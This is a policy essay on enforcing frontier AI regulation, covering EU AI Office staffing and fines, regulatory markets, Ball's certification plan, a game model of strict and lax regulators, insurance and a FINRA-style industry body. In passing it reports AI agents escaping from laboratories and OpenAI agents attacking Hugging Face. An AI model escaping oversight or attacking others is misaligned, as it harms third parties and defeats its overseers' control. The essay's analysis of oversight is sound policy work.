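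The Commission also rarely comes close to its maximum. In July 2026 it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. Christoph puts Alphabet's turnover at more than €300 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3 per cent of it. At the same rate, the developer in the example would face a fine of €120 million, which it would willingly pay for a gain of €500 million.

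Fines are also slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. In a short AI race, a fine that slow could come too late to matter.

A restriction or recall would hurt a company more than a fine and take effect faster. Losing the EU market for a new flagship model could cost far more than eleven days of revenue, and the Commission can restrict one version without banning a company. But a recall would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so the threat deters companies only if they think the Commission would accept that harm. Cornelißen advises project managers to plan for a model disappearing from the EU, but describes a recall as unlikely. Frontier developers probably also think it is unlikely.

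American politics makes any severe penalty riskier for the EU. Soares reports that after the Google fine, President Trump accused Brussels of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most of the developers the Office supervises are American, but this also means the EU has less reason than Washington to protect them as national champions. Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

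### Can the Office afford to check?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told Parliament a month earlier that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. If about a dozen developers matter most, that is around three safety specialists for each. The same people have to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and the Office recently became responsible for supervising many AI products as well as the models they are built on.

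The Office has a modest budget for outside help. It began in 2024 with about €46.5 million, mostly moved from existing EU programmes, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million over several years for technical safety work. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the new enforcement tasks, but these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which is more than the entire Office has today.

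Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, but in the first round of requests, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Those questions are easy to ask because anyone can see whether a company has published its summary of training data, whereas finding out whether a model's safeguards work takes weeks and rare skills.

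The Code does make checking easier for the Office. Developers must send it a written account of their reasoning, and outside evaluators do some of the testing at no cost to the public. The Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A tip from an employee can save the Office months of work at almost no expense.

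These channels do only part of what tripartism would. Under the AI Act, the Scientific Panel can issue an alert and a whistleblower can send evidence, but neither can take a developer to court under these provisions. Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell which warnings the Office has ignored.

The worked game also requires that checking be worth its cost to the state, or that something compel the state to keep checking. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office doesn't fund itself by catching violators. The Act sets no minimum number of model evaluations per year, and the Office could hold dialogues indefinitely without breaking any rule. For now, its motive for checking is mostly political. Agents escaping from laboratories have made AI safety news in Europe, and another incident could embarrass a Commissioner. After a year without incidents, the case for 38 more inspectors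 would look weaker.

Direct access to models is the hardest part. In September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing some of the most powerful systems, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That access came months late, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). No one has announced an evaluation under Article 92.

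Uuk reports that The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November with the same worry. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. The Office's own November questions, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every escape, show the difficulty. A company that lies risks a fine only if the Office can find an escape missing from the list, and for that it would need the companies' internal logs or people inside who could read them. In January 2027 the Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open how much access they should have and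 what they may publish.

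## How would a regulatory market for AI work?

The EU's AI Office has about three safety specialists for each of the most important developers. A regulatory market would move most of the specialists' work to private companies and non-profits, which the government would license to sell regulation to developers. Every developer would have to buy from one of these licensed regulators, and officials would spend their time checking the regulators.

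Gillian Hadfield outlined the general idea in a 2017 book on law in a global economy. Clark and Hadfield's December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, applied it to AI, with commercial drones as the main example. Both authors had ties to OpenAI at the time and suggested that its safety and policy team might one day leave to become a start-up regulator. They revised the paper in 2023 and published it in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. The basic design has hardly changed, but the main example is now testing whether frontier models can help with biological weapons.

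### Outcomes, licences and switching

The government first sets a required outcome, as a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, the number might be an accident rate, and the principle might be that the public stays confident in road safety. Aspiring regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several regulators in each field, and companies can switch between them.

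Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will invent tools as well as write rules and impose fines. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot behaviour that leads to crashes, and change the company's algorithms directly.

The government checks the private regulators' results. It might compare accident rates among different regulators' clients, search random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or hire hackers to attack drones that a regulator has approved. If a regulator fails, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

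Because every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome, regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency. Suppose two regulators both keep their clients' cars below the permitted crash rate. One charges $2 million and takes cars off the road for a week of inspections, while the other charges $1 million and reads the cars' data remotely. Companies will choose the second, and the roads will be no more dangerous.

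Clark and Hadfield wanted a market, not just a larger agency, because the money and engineers are mostly in private companies. Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, when the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. If developers had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of regulating, and engineers could leave AI companies to build them. Whether a market would correct the imbalance depends on how much developers would have to pay.

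### More than an audit

Unlike the auditor that Illinois will require, a private regulator would decide how long a developer's testing should last and what it should include, and could penalise a developer that refused to comply. In finance, technology companies already sell software that automates compliance with rules the state has written. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to write the detailed rules as well, by turning the outcomes the government sets into technical requirements.

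Clark and Hadfield found a working example in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public body, the Legal Services Board, approves and supervises the organisations that regulate lawyers, and it can seek to cancel an approval. When their preprint appeared, there were nine such regulators, funded by lawyers' fees. But some were offshoots of the professions' old governing bodies, so this is a better precedent for supervising regulators than for open competition between them.

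### Testing for help with biological weapons

Hadfield and Clark's example is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They chose it partly because developers already pay for it. In 2023, Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study whether Anthropic's systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

The government would start by announcing when it expected to license independent testing companies. It would also set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that let anyone download their models, must have a paid contract with one of these companies.

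Next, it would appoint a group of experts to award the licences. There is no agreed test for this danger yet, so the group would begin with the general principle that a testing company's work must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make terrorists or other non-state groups better at producing listed toxins. The group would decide what this means in practice, give early guidance to companies that planned to apply, and then judge the first applications.

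The group would keep re-examining the companies it had licensed, probably often at first, and would add more specific requirements as it learned. For instance, it might at first accept a month of attacks on a model by experienced biologists, and two years later also require each testing company to find nine out of ten weaknesses that government experts had planted in a model.

Hadfield and Clark don't say what happens when a model fails a test. Private regulators could impose requirements on their clients, which might include delaying a release. Under the 2019 preprint's proposal, they could also have revoked a company's licence to operate. This matters because a tester that cannot stop a release can do little more than advise the company.

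### One regulator, several countries

A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with facial recognition, where the aim is for systems to work equally well for different demographic groups. In their example, seven regulators use three methods between them, and each country licenses the regulators it trusts.

| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
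|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 3** | Audit the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| **4 to 6** | Run statistical tests on the system in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| **7** | Ask panels of people, like juries, to judge cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, while one that hires Regulator 7 would need a second regulator to enter Japan. Each country can still set its own targets, which the regulator applies there, so the three governments don't have to agree on a common rule. Hadfield and Clark think this could work even between the United States and China.

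Medical device regulation is a partial precedent. Several governments spent 18 years trying to harmonise their rules and gave up in 2011. A later programme let a manufacturer hire one private auditor, whose report Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States would all accept. Between January 2017 and August 2018, participation rose from 222 to 2,711 manufacturers. However, these auditors apply the governments' own rules, so the programme is evidence only for the cross-border part of the plan.

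Small or poor countries could benefit from other countries' checks. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, suggest that a government could admit AI products verified by any body licensed within a trusted network. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of oversight. But if many governments rely on each other's checks, they may free-ride and all spend too little on checking, a risk raised in the 2019 preprint.

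Facial recognition is also an easy case because a biased system mostly harms people where it is used, whereas a model that helps somebody make a pathogen can harm people anywhere. If one country licenses a lax testing company and a developer releases its model there, other countries' stricter licences offer little protection, especially once copies of the model have spread.

### Counting disasters that have not happened

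Suppose two regulators, one strict and one lax, have five clients each. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lax regulator's clients has a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a spotless record, but the lax one still has a 60 per cent chance. A government looking only at the records would usually see no difference, although the lax regulator is allowing ten times as much risk.

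A government could easily compare two car regulators by counting crashes. If they oversaw equally large fleets, and one fleet had 1,000 crashes a year while the other had 100, the government would notice within weeks.

Regulators can safely compete on cost only if the government can tell which of them are failing. If it can't, developers will prefer lax regulators, which will probably be cheaper and quicker. Revoking a regulator's licence after a catastrophe has exposed the problem will not undo the harm.

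The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as how often its own experts can break the models each regulator has approved. The experts might attack a sample of these models, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest hacking drones. If they broke six of ten models approved by one regulator and one of ten approved by another, the government would have good reason to investigate the first. But there are few frontier models to sample, and the experts can only try attacks they think of. Someone would also have to estimate how much each broken safeguard mattered, because breaking a model's safeguards is not the same as making a weapon.

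Some harms from frontier AI, such as fraud and perhaps some cyberattacks, are common enough to count, so a regulatory market could probably set numerical targets for them. For weapons and loss of control, the "outcome" would be an expert judgment about a company's testing. That is closer to an agency approving a company's rulebook, as in Braithwaite's model, than to measuring an accident rate.

### Too few customers

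Hadfield and Clark concede that a market may not work if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them, or it has little reason to improve its methods.

Frontier AI has few developers. If twelve developers split evenly among four regulators, each regulator would have three clients, and losing one would cost it about a third of its income. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for regulatory markets because developers would usually choose and pay their overseers. The pressure to please developers is stronger when each one provides so much of a regulator's income.

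A small market also weakens the government's main threat, which is to close a regulator that does its job badly. If there are only two regulators and the government closes one, all its clients must go to the other, which then has no competitor. The government would hesitate to do this, and both regulators would know it. Clark and Hadfield drew a similar lesson from the credit rating agencies, which had become so embedded in financial rules that the threat to withdraw their approved status was hard to believe.

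Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, which would stop one regulator from dominating but would not create more customers. A global market would help more, as would letting regulators serve the many businesses that build products on frontier models, although checking a bank's chatbot takes different skills from checking whether a model can help make a toxin. Regulators might also lose their independence. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models these markets mathematically, raises the question of whether start-up regulators could survive without AI companies buying them.

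The small number of developers also weakens Hadfield and Clark's argument that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With a dozen frontier developers, it would supervise four or five regulators instead of twelve companies, which saves much less work.

### Who can judge the regulators?

Judging a test can be easier than designing one. A panel of biologists might recognise a weak test for weapons risk even if it could not design a good one. The government could also compare several regulators, and each would have a reason to report a rival that was cheating.

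In the biological weapons example, the expert group makes the hardest decision, which is how much confidence is enough. An agency in Braithwaite's scheme faces the same decision when a developer proposes a 20 per cent threshold. Hadfield and Clark concede that the government would still need its own experts to make this judgment, even though the market would relieve it of most of the testing.

The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, brought together 33 experts in April 2024 to discuss how to put the proposal into practice. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments needed clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster procedures. They also found that licensing systems and insurance arrangements needed further work, and they recommended pilot projects.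 Because the group was invited to develop the idea, the gaps it identified are more informative than its optimism.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht worries that private regulators could worsen the shortage of public expertise. If private regulators handled everyday problems, politicians would have less reason to pay for government experts, who might then be missing when a really dangerous model appeared. Leicht was replying to a proposal for a voluntary scheme, but the point applies to a compulsory one too. He also expects governments to treat the most advanced models as matters of national security. They might exempt those models from private oversight, or require private regulators to meet security standards so expensive that few could enter the market.

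Developers' fees would pay for the private regulators' work, which would protect that part of the system from budget cuts. The government's supervision would still depend on public money and political will. Hadfield and Clark point to the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also warn that after a serious accident, legislators might start dictating the details themselves. If companies expected this, they would have less reason to cooperate with private regulators.

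### Dean Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, proposed that developers choose private oversight in return for legal protection. He credits Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration, but his plan differs from theirs in important ways.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
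|---|---|---|
| **Must developers join?** | Yes | No, and they can leave |
| **What do they get?** | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models |
| **What does government decide?** | The outcomes, and who gets a licence | Who gets a licence, with targets for incidents perhaps later |
| **What can the private body do to them?** | Impose requirements and fines | Withdraw the certificate, and so the legal protection |

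A government commission would license the private bodies, based mainly on their technical ability and independence from industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers it certifies once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) when a user's misuse of its model caused the harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have faced lawsuits over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

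Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a phone to cheat thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also argues that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. In an earlier version, Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, he also wrote that fear of lawsuits can encourage secrecy, because a company that discovers an unusual danger may keep quiet so that it can later claim in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

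The telephone comparison is weakest for the risks that worry frontier regulators most. A model might give a novice the skill to make a weapon, whereas a phone line doesn't teach a caller how to commit fraud. Ball leaves room for a compromise in which the protection would end above some level of harm, such as $500 million in damage.

To discourage lax regulation, Ball would make every client of a private body lose its protection if the body lost its licence. In his example, a private body secretly lets a developer skip an expensive security fix, attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users, and the body loses its licence. Its careful clients can move to another body, but the careless developer may find none that will accept it. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues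 that the private bodies would still risk too little, since they would lose only future income, and proposes that they put up capital in advance.

The voluntary design also limits how strict a certifier can be. If a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $100 million a year and certification costs $20 million, it will join. If the certifier then demands an extra month of testing that would cost $500 million in lost sales, the developer will leave. Ball regards this choice as a market test of whether private oversight works better than the courts, but it only shows which one developers prefer, and the public might prefer the extra month of testing.

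Leicht thinks the incentive would fail when it mattered most. A developer that believed its next model would transform the world would care little about lawsuits afterwards, and might opt out. The incentive also depends on developers fearing the courts. According to an essay in The Dispatch, this fear comes largely from not knowing how judges will apply the law to AI. A later draft bill by Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, set out to make the law clearer. If legislators did clarify the law, developers might have less reason to seek protection from it.

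## What would keep private AI regulators strict?

In a regulatory market, a developer picks and pays its regulator, so it can choose a lenient one. Suppose two licensed regulators each charge $1 million to test a new model. One is known for finding flaws that take a month to fix, and the other for finding very little. If a month's delay would cost the developer $500 million in sales, it would choose the lenient regulator even at fifty times the price. The strict regulator would lose clients until it relaxed its standards or closed.

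Some supporters of private oversight also worry about conflicts of interest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compared three American plans for outside checks and ranked OpenAI's as the weakest at separating developers from their testers, because each developer would hire its own auditor. Licensing private regulators doesn't remove the conflict either, because developers would still choose and pay them, as AI Frontiers objected.

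A developer might want a strict regulator because customers may trust its product more if a demanding tester has approved it, especially if a rival can show that it used a better tester. But customers mostly care about harms to themselves. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it gives wrong answers, and has little reason to pay extra for a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

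### A game with strict and lax regulators

In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han use a game to work out how a government could pay private regulators so that they stay strict. The players are 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. The government is not a player, but it decides how to pay the regulators and can force every company to work with one.

Regulators move first, choosing to be strict or lax. A strict regulator spends money on good tools and staff and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a lax one saves the money and catches nobody. Before any government payment, the strict regulator loses 1 and the lax one breaks even.

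The companies see what their regulator has chosen, and then race each other in pairs to build a new AI capability. Each follows one of three strategies:

- always be safe;
- always be unsafe;
- be safe only under a strict regulator.

In the main example, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast but creates a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The prize is worth 100, averaged over the time a safe race would take. Two safe companies each have an even chance of winning, so each expects 50, minus a small cost for precautions. Two unsafe companies finish faster but keep the prize only 40 per cent of the time, so each expects 50 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 30. Both would do better if both were safe. But a safe company that races an unsafe one under a lax regulator loses and gets nothing, so it drops its precautions too.

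A strict regulator slows any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed, and a safe rival then wins two times in three. Against an unsafe company, a safe one expects 0.6 × ⅔ × 100 = 40, while a second unsafe company would expect only about 25. Companies therefore do best by being safe only when the regulator is strict. Their safety depends on whether regulators pay the extra cost of strictness, and regulators don't pay it without help from the government.

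### Bounties and vigilant pay

The government can't tell strict regulators from lax ones. If it paid them all the same amount, lax regulators would still be better off by 1, so the payment wouldn't encourage strictness. Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare two other ways to pay. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. "Vigilant" pay goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows what regulators earn when the payment is 1.2.

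| What companies do | Bounty, strict regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant pay, strict regulator | Vigilant pay, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe only under a strict regulator** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most. Under a bounty, a strict regulator spends 1 on catching unsafe companies, but the companies see this and act safely, so it catches nobody and ends with a payoff of −1. A lax regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore become lax, and the companies then become unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the strict regulator never collects it. In simulations of the game, companies ended up behaving as if there were no regulators.

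Under vigilant pay, the strict regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 because its companies are safe, and ends with 0.2. The lax regulator loses the payment because its companies are unsafe, and ends with 0. The regulator therefore earns money for deterring unsafe behaviour, even in years when it catches none.

The payment has to be large enough to cover the cost of being strict. Call the payment *g*, the profits of strict and lax regulators before payment *r_h* and *r_l*, and the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company *p_l*. Two companies race under each regulator, and it keeps its payment only if it catches both, which a lax regulator does with probability *p_l*². Strictness pays if *r_h* + *g* is more than *r_l* + *g* × *p_l*². Rearranged, this gives

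*g* > (*r_l* − *r_h*) / (1 − *p_l*²).

In the example, the threshold is (0 − (−1)) / (1 − 0) = 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. If lax regulators caught half of all unsafe companies, the threshold would rise to 1.33 and 1.2 would be too little. A lax regulator would sometimes keep its payment by luck, so the government would have to offer more to make being strict worthwhile.

Vigilant pay fails when companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A strict regulator then catches both companies only 36 per cent of the time, so it expects 1.2 × 0.36 = 0.43 from the government. Being strict costs it 1, which leaves an expected loss of 0.57, while a lax regulator gets 0. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make strictness worthwhile. Companies behave like this when the gain from speed outweighs the consequences of being caught, which may be true of a developer that thinks it is close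 to a decisive breakthrough.

The last row of the table shows a slower problem. Once companies are reliably safe, lax regulators earn 1.2 and strict ones 0.2, so regulators become lax and unsafe behaviour returns. Partly for this reason, vigilant pay made strict regulators common but never universal in the simulations.

Rewards for catching unsafe creators worked better in a game modelled by Alalawi and colleagues, who include Bova, Di Stefano and Han, but creators in that game cannot adjust their behaviour to the particular regulator they face. A regulator's expected reward also shrinks as regulation succeeds and fewer creators are unsafe. Regulation worked in their game too when users avoided AI whose regulator had a bad reputation. This arrangement is closer to vigilant pay, because a lax regulator loses its funding.

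In the 2024 journal version of *Both eyes open*, a market that mixed the two payments survived with slightly weaker results when a tenth of the money went on bounties, but collapsed when a fifth did. Governments could also create a bounty by accident if they awarded contracts using public ratings that gave the most credit to regulators with the most catches. Bounties also reward regulators for exaggerating what they find.

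### The government still has to look

Vigilant pay works only if somebody discovers the unsafe companies that regulators missed. In the game, the government always does. If it discovered only half of them, a lax regulator would keep its payment half the time and earn 0.6 on average, three times what a strict one earns. To make strictness more profitable with a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than five failures in six. If it can discover only one in four, the payment has to exceed 4, so a government that saves on inspectors has to pay private regulators more.

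A government that could find five out of six failures would also have much of the capacity it needs to regulate the companies itself. Bova, Di Stefano and Han accept that government monitoring is essential and describe the market as a complement to it.

Several other assumptions make regulation work better in the game than it would in reality. In the game, companies know exactly how strict their regulator is, the government can make every company take part, and no company can move to a country with laxer rules. Companies and regulators also copy whoever is doing best, although a large AI company probably plans further ahead than that. With 10 AI companies instead of 50, vigilant pay still reduced risk but by less, which matters because there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

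The most important assumption for this question is that the game matches companies with regulators, so companies can't choose their own. The game accounts for shopping for a lenient regulator only indirectly, by assuming that strictness is less profitable. It also leaves out collusion. Its designers argue that a company would find it hard to capture most of the regulators in a market. That is true if the company can't choose among them, but a company that can choose needs only one friendly regulator.

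They also compare the market with a government that inspects companies directly and is equally good at catching them. The government is better at preventing unsafe behaviour where society wants it prevented, because it never turns lax. The market does better overall only because the government also slows companies down when the risks are low. That advantage shrinks as the harm to outsiders grows, and in the game overregulation is no longer a serious concern once this harm reaches about a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology sooner. For catastrophic risks, public inspectors therefore do better in the game, provided they are as good as private ones. Hadfield and Clark proposed a market because they doubt that public inspectors would be as good.

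### Five ways to change the incentives

Vigilant pay changes what the regulator earns but still lets the developer choose its regulator. Other proposals change who chooses the regulator, who pays it, or who loses money when a check fails.

| Remedy | Who chooses the regulator? | Who pays? | What does a lax regulator lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assignment by the state** | Government, perhaps by lot | The developer, at a fixed fee | Future assignments |
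| **Common fund** | The developer or the fund | All developers together | Future grants |
| **Liability of the regulator** | The developer | The developer | Damages after an accident |
| **Mandatory insurance** | The developer chooses an insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer pays the claims |
| **Supervised industry body** | Nobody, because there is only one | All members | Its independence or its powers, if the state acts |

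The most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lax regulator is to assign regulators to them. Suppose there are twelve developers and four regulators, one of them lax. If developers could choose, all twelve might pick the lax one, while a lottery would send it about three. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports assignment, though it also changed several other features of the auditors' work.

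The main objection to assignment is that it removes the competition that was supposed to make private regulators inventive. A regulator that gets its clients by lottery has no reason to find a cheaper or better test. The government could weight the lottery so that regulators that do well in its own checks get more developers, but that again depends on its ability to judge them. Assignment is also not enough on its own. In the Bova game, companies can't choose their regulator, yet the regulators still turn lax unless the government pays them in the right way, because strictness costs money whoever the client is.

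### A common fund

If every developer paid into one fund and the fund paid the regulators, a regulator would not lose income by upsetting a developer. According to Tech Policy Press, this might help the organisations that already assess AI models, because many are small and can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

Charitable funding is an alternative, but the sums are modest. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent safety audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough to fund 14 staff for two years (Fortune, 2026). Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

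Paying regulators from a shared fund has two weaknesses. If contributions are voluntary, each developer would rather let the others pay, so the law would probably have to make contributions compulsory. And although a developer couldn't cut a strict regulator's pay, it could still delay tests or limit the regulator's access to its model.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest that a company commit to several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models it had not released. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Neutral donors or the public would pay for those standards. The public's share would be much smaller than the cost of a full inspectorate, but a legislature could still cut it.

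### Making the regulator pay for its mistakes

A court could also hold a regulator partly liable for harm caused by a model it approved carelessly. In the 2024 version of *Both eyes open*, a large enough penalty for negligence made lax regulators disappear except where the risks were very low. These penalties can be smaller than those needed to deter a developer, because a regulator doesn't win the race and so gains much less from cheating.

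If courts punish regulators for missing a flaw, good regulators could leave the market along with bad ones, because even the best testers will sometimes miss one. The law could protect a regulator that did everything it reasonably could and was honest about how much confidence its tests justified. Judges would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable test for weapons risk, which nobody yet knows.

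A private regulator also can't lose more through liability than it owns. A firm with $20 million in assets loses the same amount whether the disaster it failed to prevent costs $50 million or $50 billion. Requiring regulators to put up capital in advance, as has been proposed, would ensure that they had something to lose, but a small firm couldn't put up enough to cover the harm.

An essay in AI Frontiers, republished by LawAI, proposes relying on insurers instead, because they have more capital than private regulators. The law would require developers to buy liability insurance, so an insurer that underestimated a developer's risk could lose its own money. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and a careless one has a 1 per cent chance. Covering them would cost an insurer an average of $1 million and $10 million a year respectively.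 An insurer that charged the careless developer only $1 million would expect to lose $9 million a year, whereas a private regulator that understated the same developer's risk would gain a client.

But the loss would usually take a long time to appear. The insurer has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim from the careless developer, and in the meantime the low price would win business. Competition could therefore push insurers towards leniency too. Rules that make insurers hold reserves would limit this, though someone has to estimate the risk to set their size.

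An insurer whose policy covers up to $5 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion. Many precautions would reduce the risk of both, so insurance would still help. The state could sell cover above the private limit and charge each developer according to its risk, but it would need its own experts to set the price.

Insurance also depends on the courts, because an insurer pays only what its client owes. Ball's plan to shield certified developers from lawsuits over misuse would remove many of the claims that make an insurer careful, so a legislature that combined the plan with insurance would give insurers less reason to be strict.

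Insurers would have to learn which developers are careful. According to a commentary in Fortune, outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety from one with mediocre practices. An insurer could hire a private regulator to find out, which may be the best way to combine the two remedies. The regulator would then work for a company that loses money if the report is too lenient. Some insurers may already see the need, since the AI Underwriting Company is one of AVERI's funders.

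### One regulator for the whole industry

If there were only one regulator, developers could not shop around for a lenient one. American stockbrokers already work under such an arrangement. Brokerage firms pay for their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose frequent inspections impressed Braithwaite. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. Its board must have more governors representing the public than governors from the industry.

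In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Leading developers would fund it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved effective, they could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

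Leaders of several rival companies welcomed the idea. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Their support makes the plan easier to carry out, but it may also be a sign that they don't expect the regulator to be strict with them.

The strongest argument for an industry-wide private regulator is that its rules bind every developer. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes one that could require every developer's models to withstand the same expert attacks before release, so no developer would fall behind by complying. Because industry would fund it, the regulator could also pay market wages, which government agencies can't. Companies could lend their safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

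### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics, several of whom Kahn cites, say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said fines are so low that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. In the game's terms, he is describing a fine that is smaller than the gain from neglect.

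In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG worked from public information, and it has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms in securities disputes. Bennett's complaint carries more weight because he had seen the cases from inside. Still, none of these critics compares FINRA with what the SEC would have done alone, and an agency with fewer inspectors might have caught even less.

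An AI body would probably be easier to capture than FINRA, which has thousands of members. If it had a dozen members, each would provide a large part of its budget, and under Lawfare's proposal each would have a board seat. Independent directors approved by the supervising agency are meant to balance them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a majority of public governors may not be enough, because the governors' own interests can shift over time until the board no longer puts the public first.

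Lawfare replies that capture threatens every form of regulation, and that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see. An official body would at least give the government and outsiders a formal role. This is a fair point about the present situation, but companies could sit on the board and keep lobbying. A market also gives each developer its own reason to seek a lenient regulator. Under a single body, a weak rule would apply to every developer, so those that fear a careless rival might vote for a stricter one.

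Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises for AI, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies as long as public authorities keep the main one. Yoshua Bengio, who led the safety work on the EU's Code, wants a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would go further and give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

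One objection to an AI agency is about who would control it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that statutes move too slowly for this technology, and imagines a body designed by industry and then given enforcement powers by Congress. But if companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government, as the law professor Aram Gavoor writes in a paper City Journal quotes, an industry body is likely to be strictest while politicians are threatening harsher regulation.

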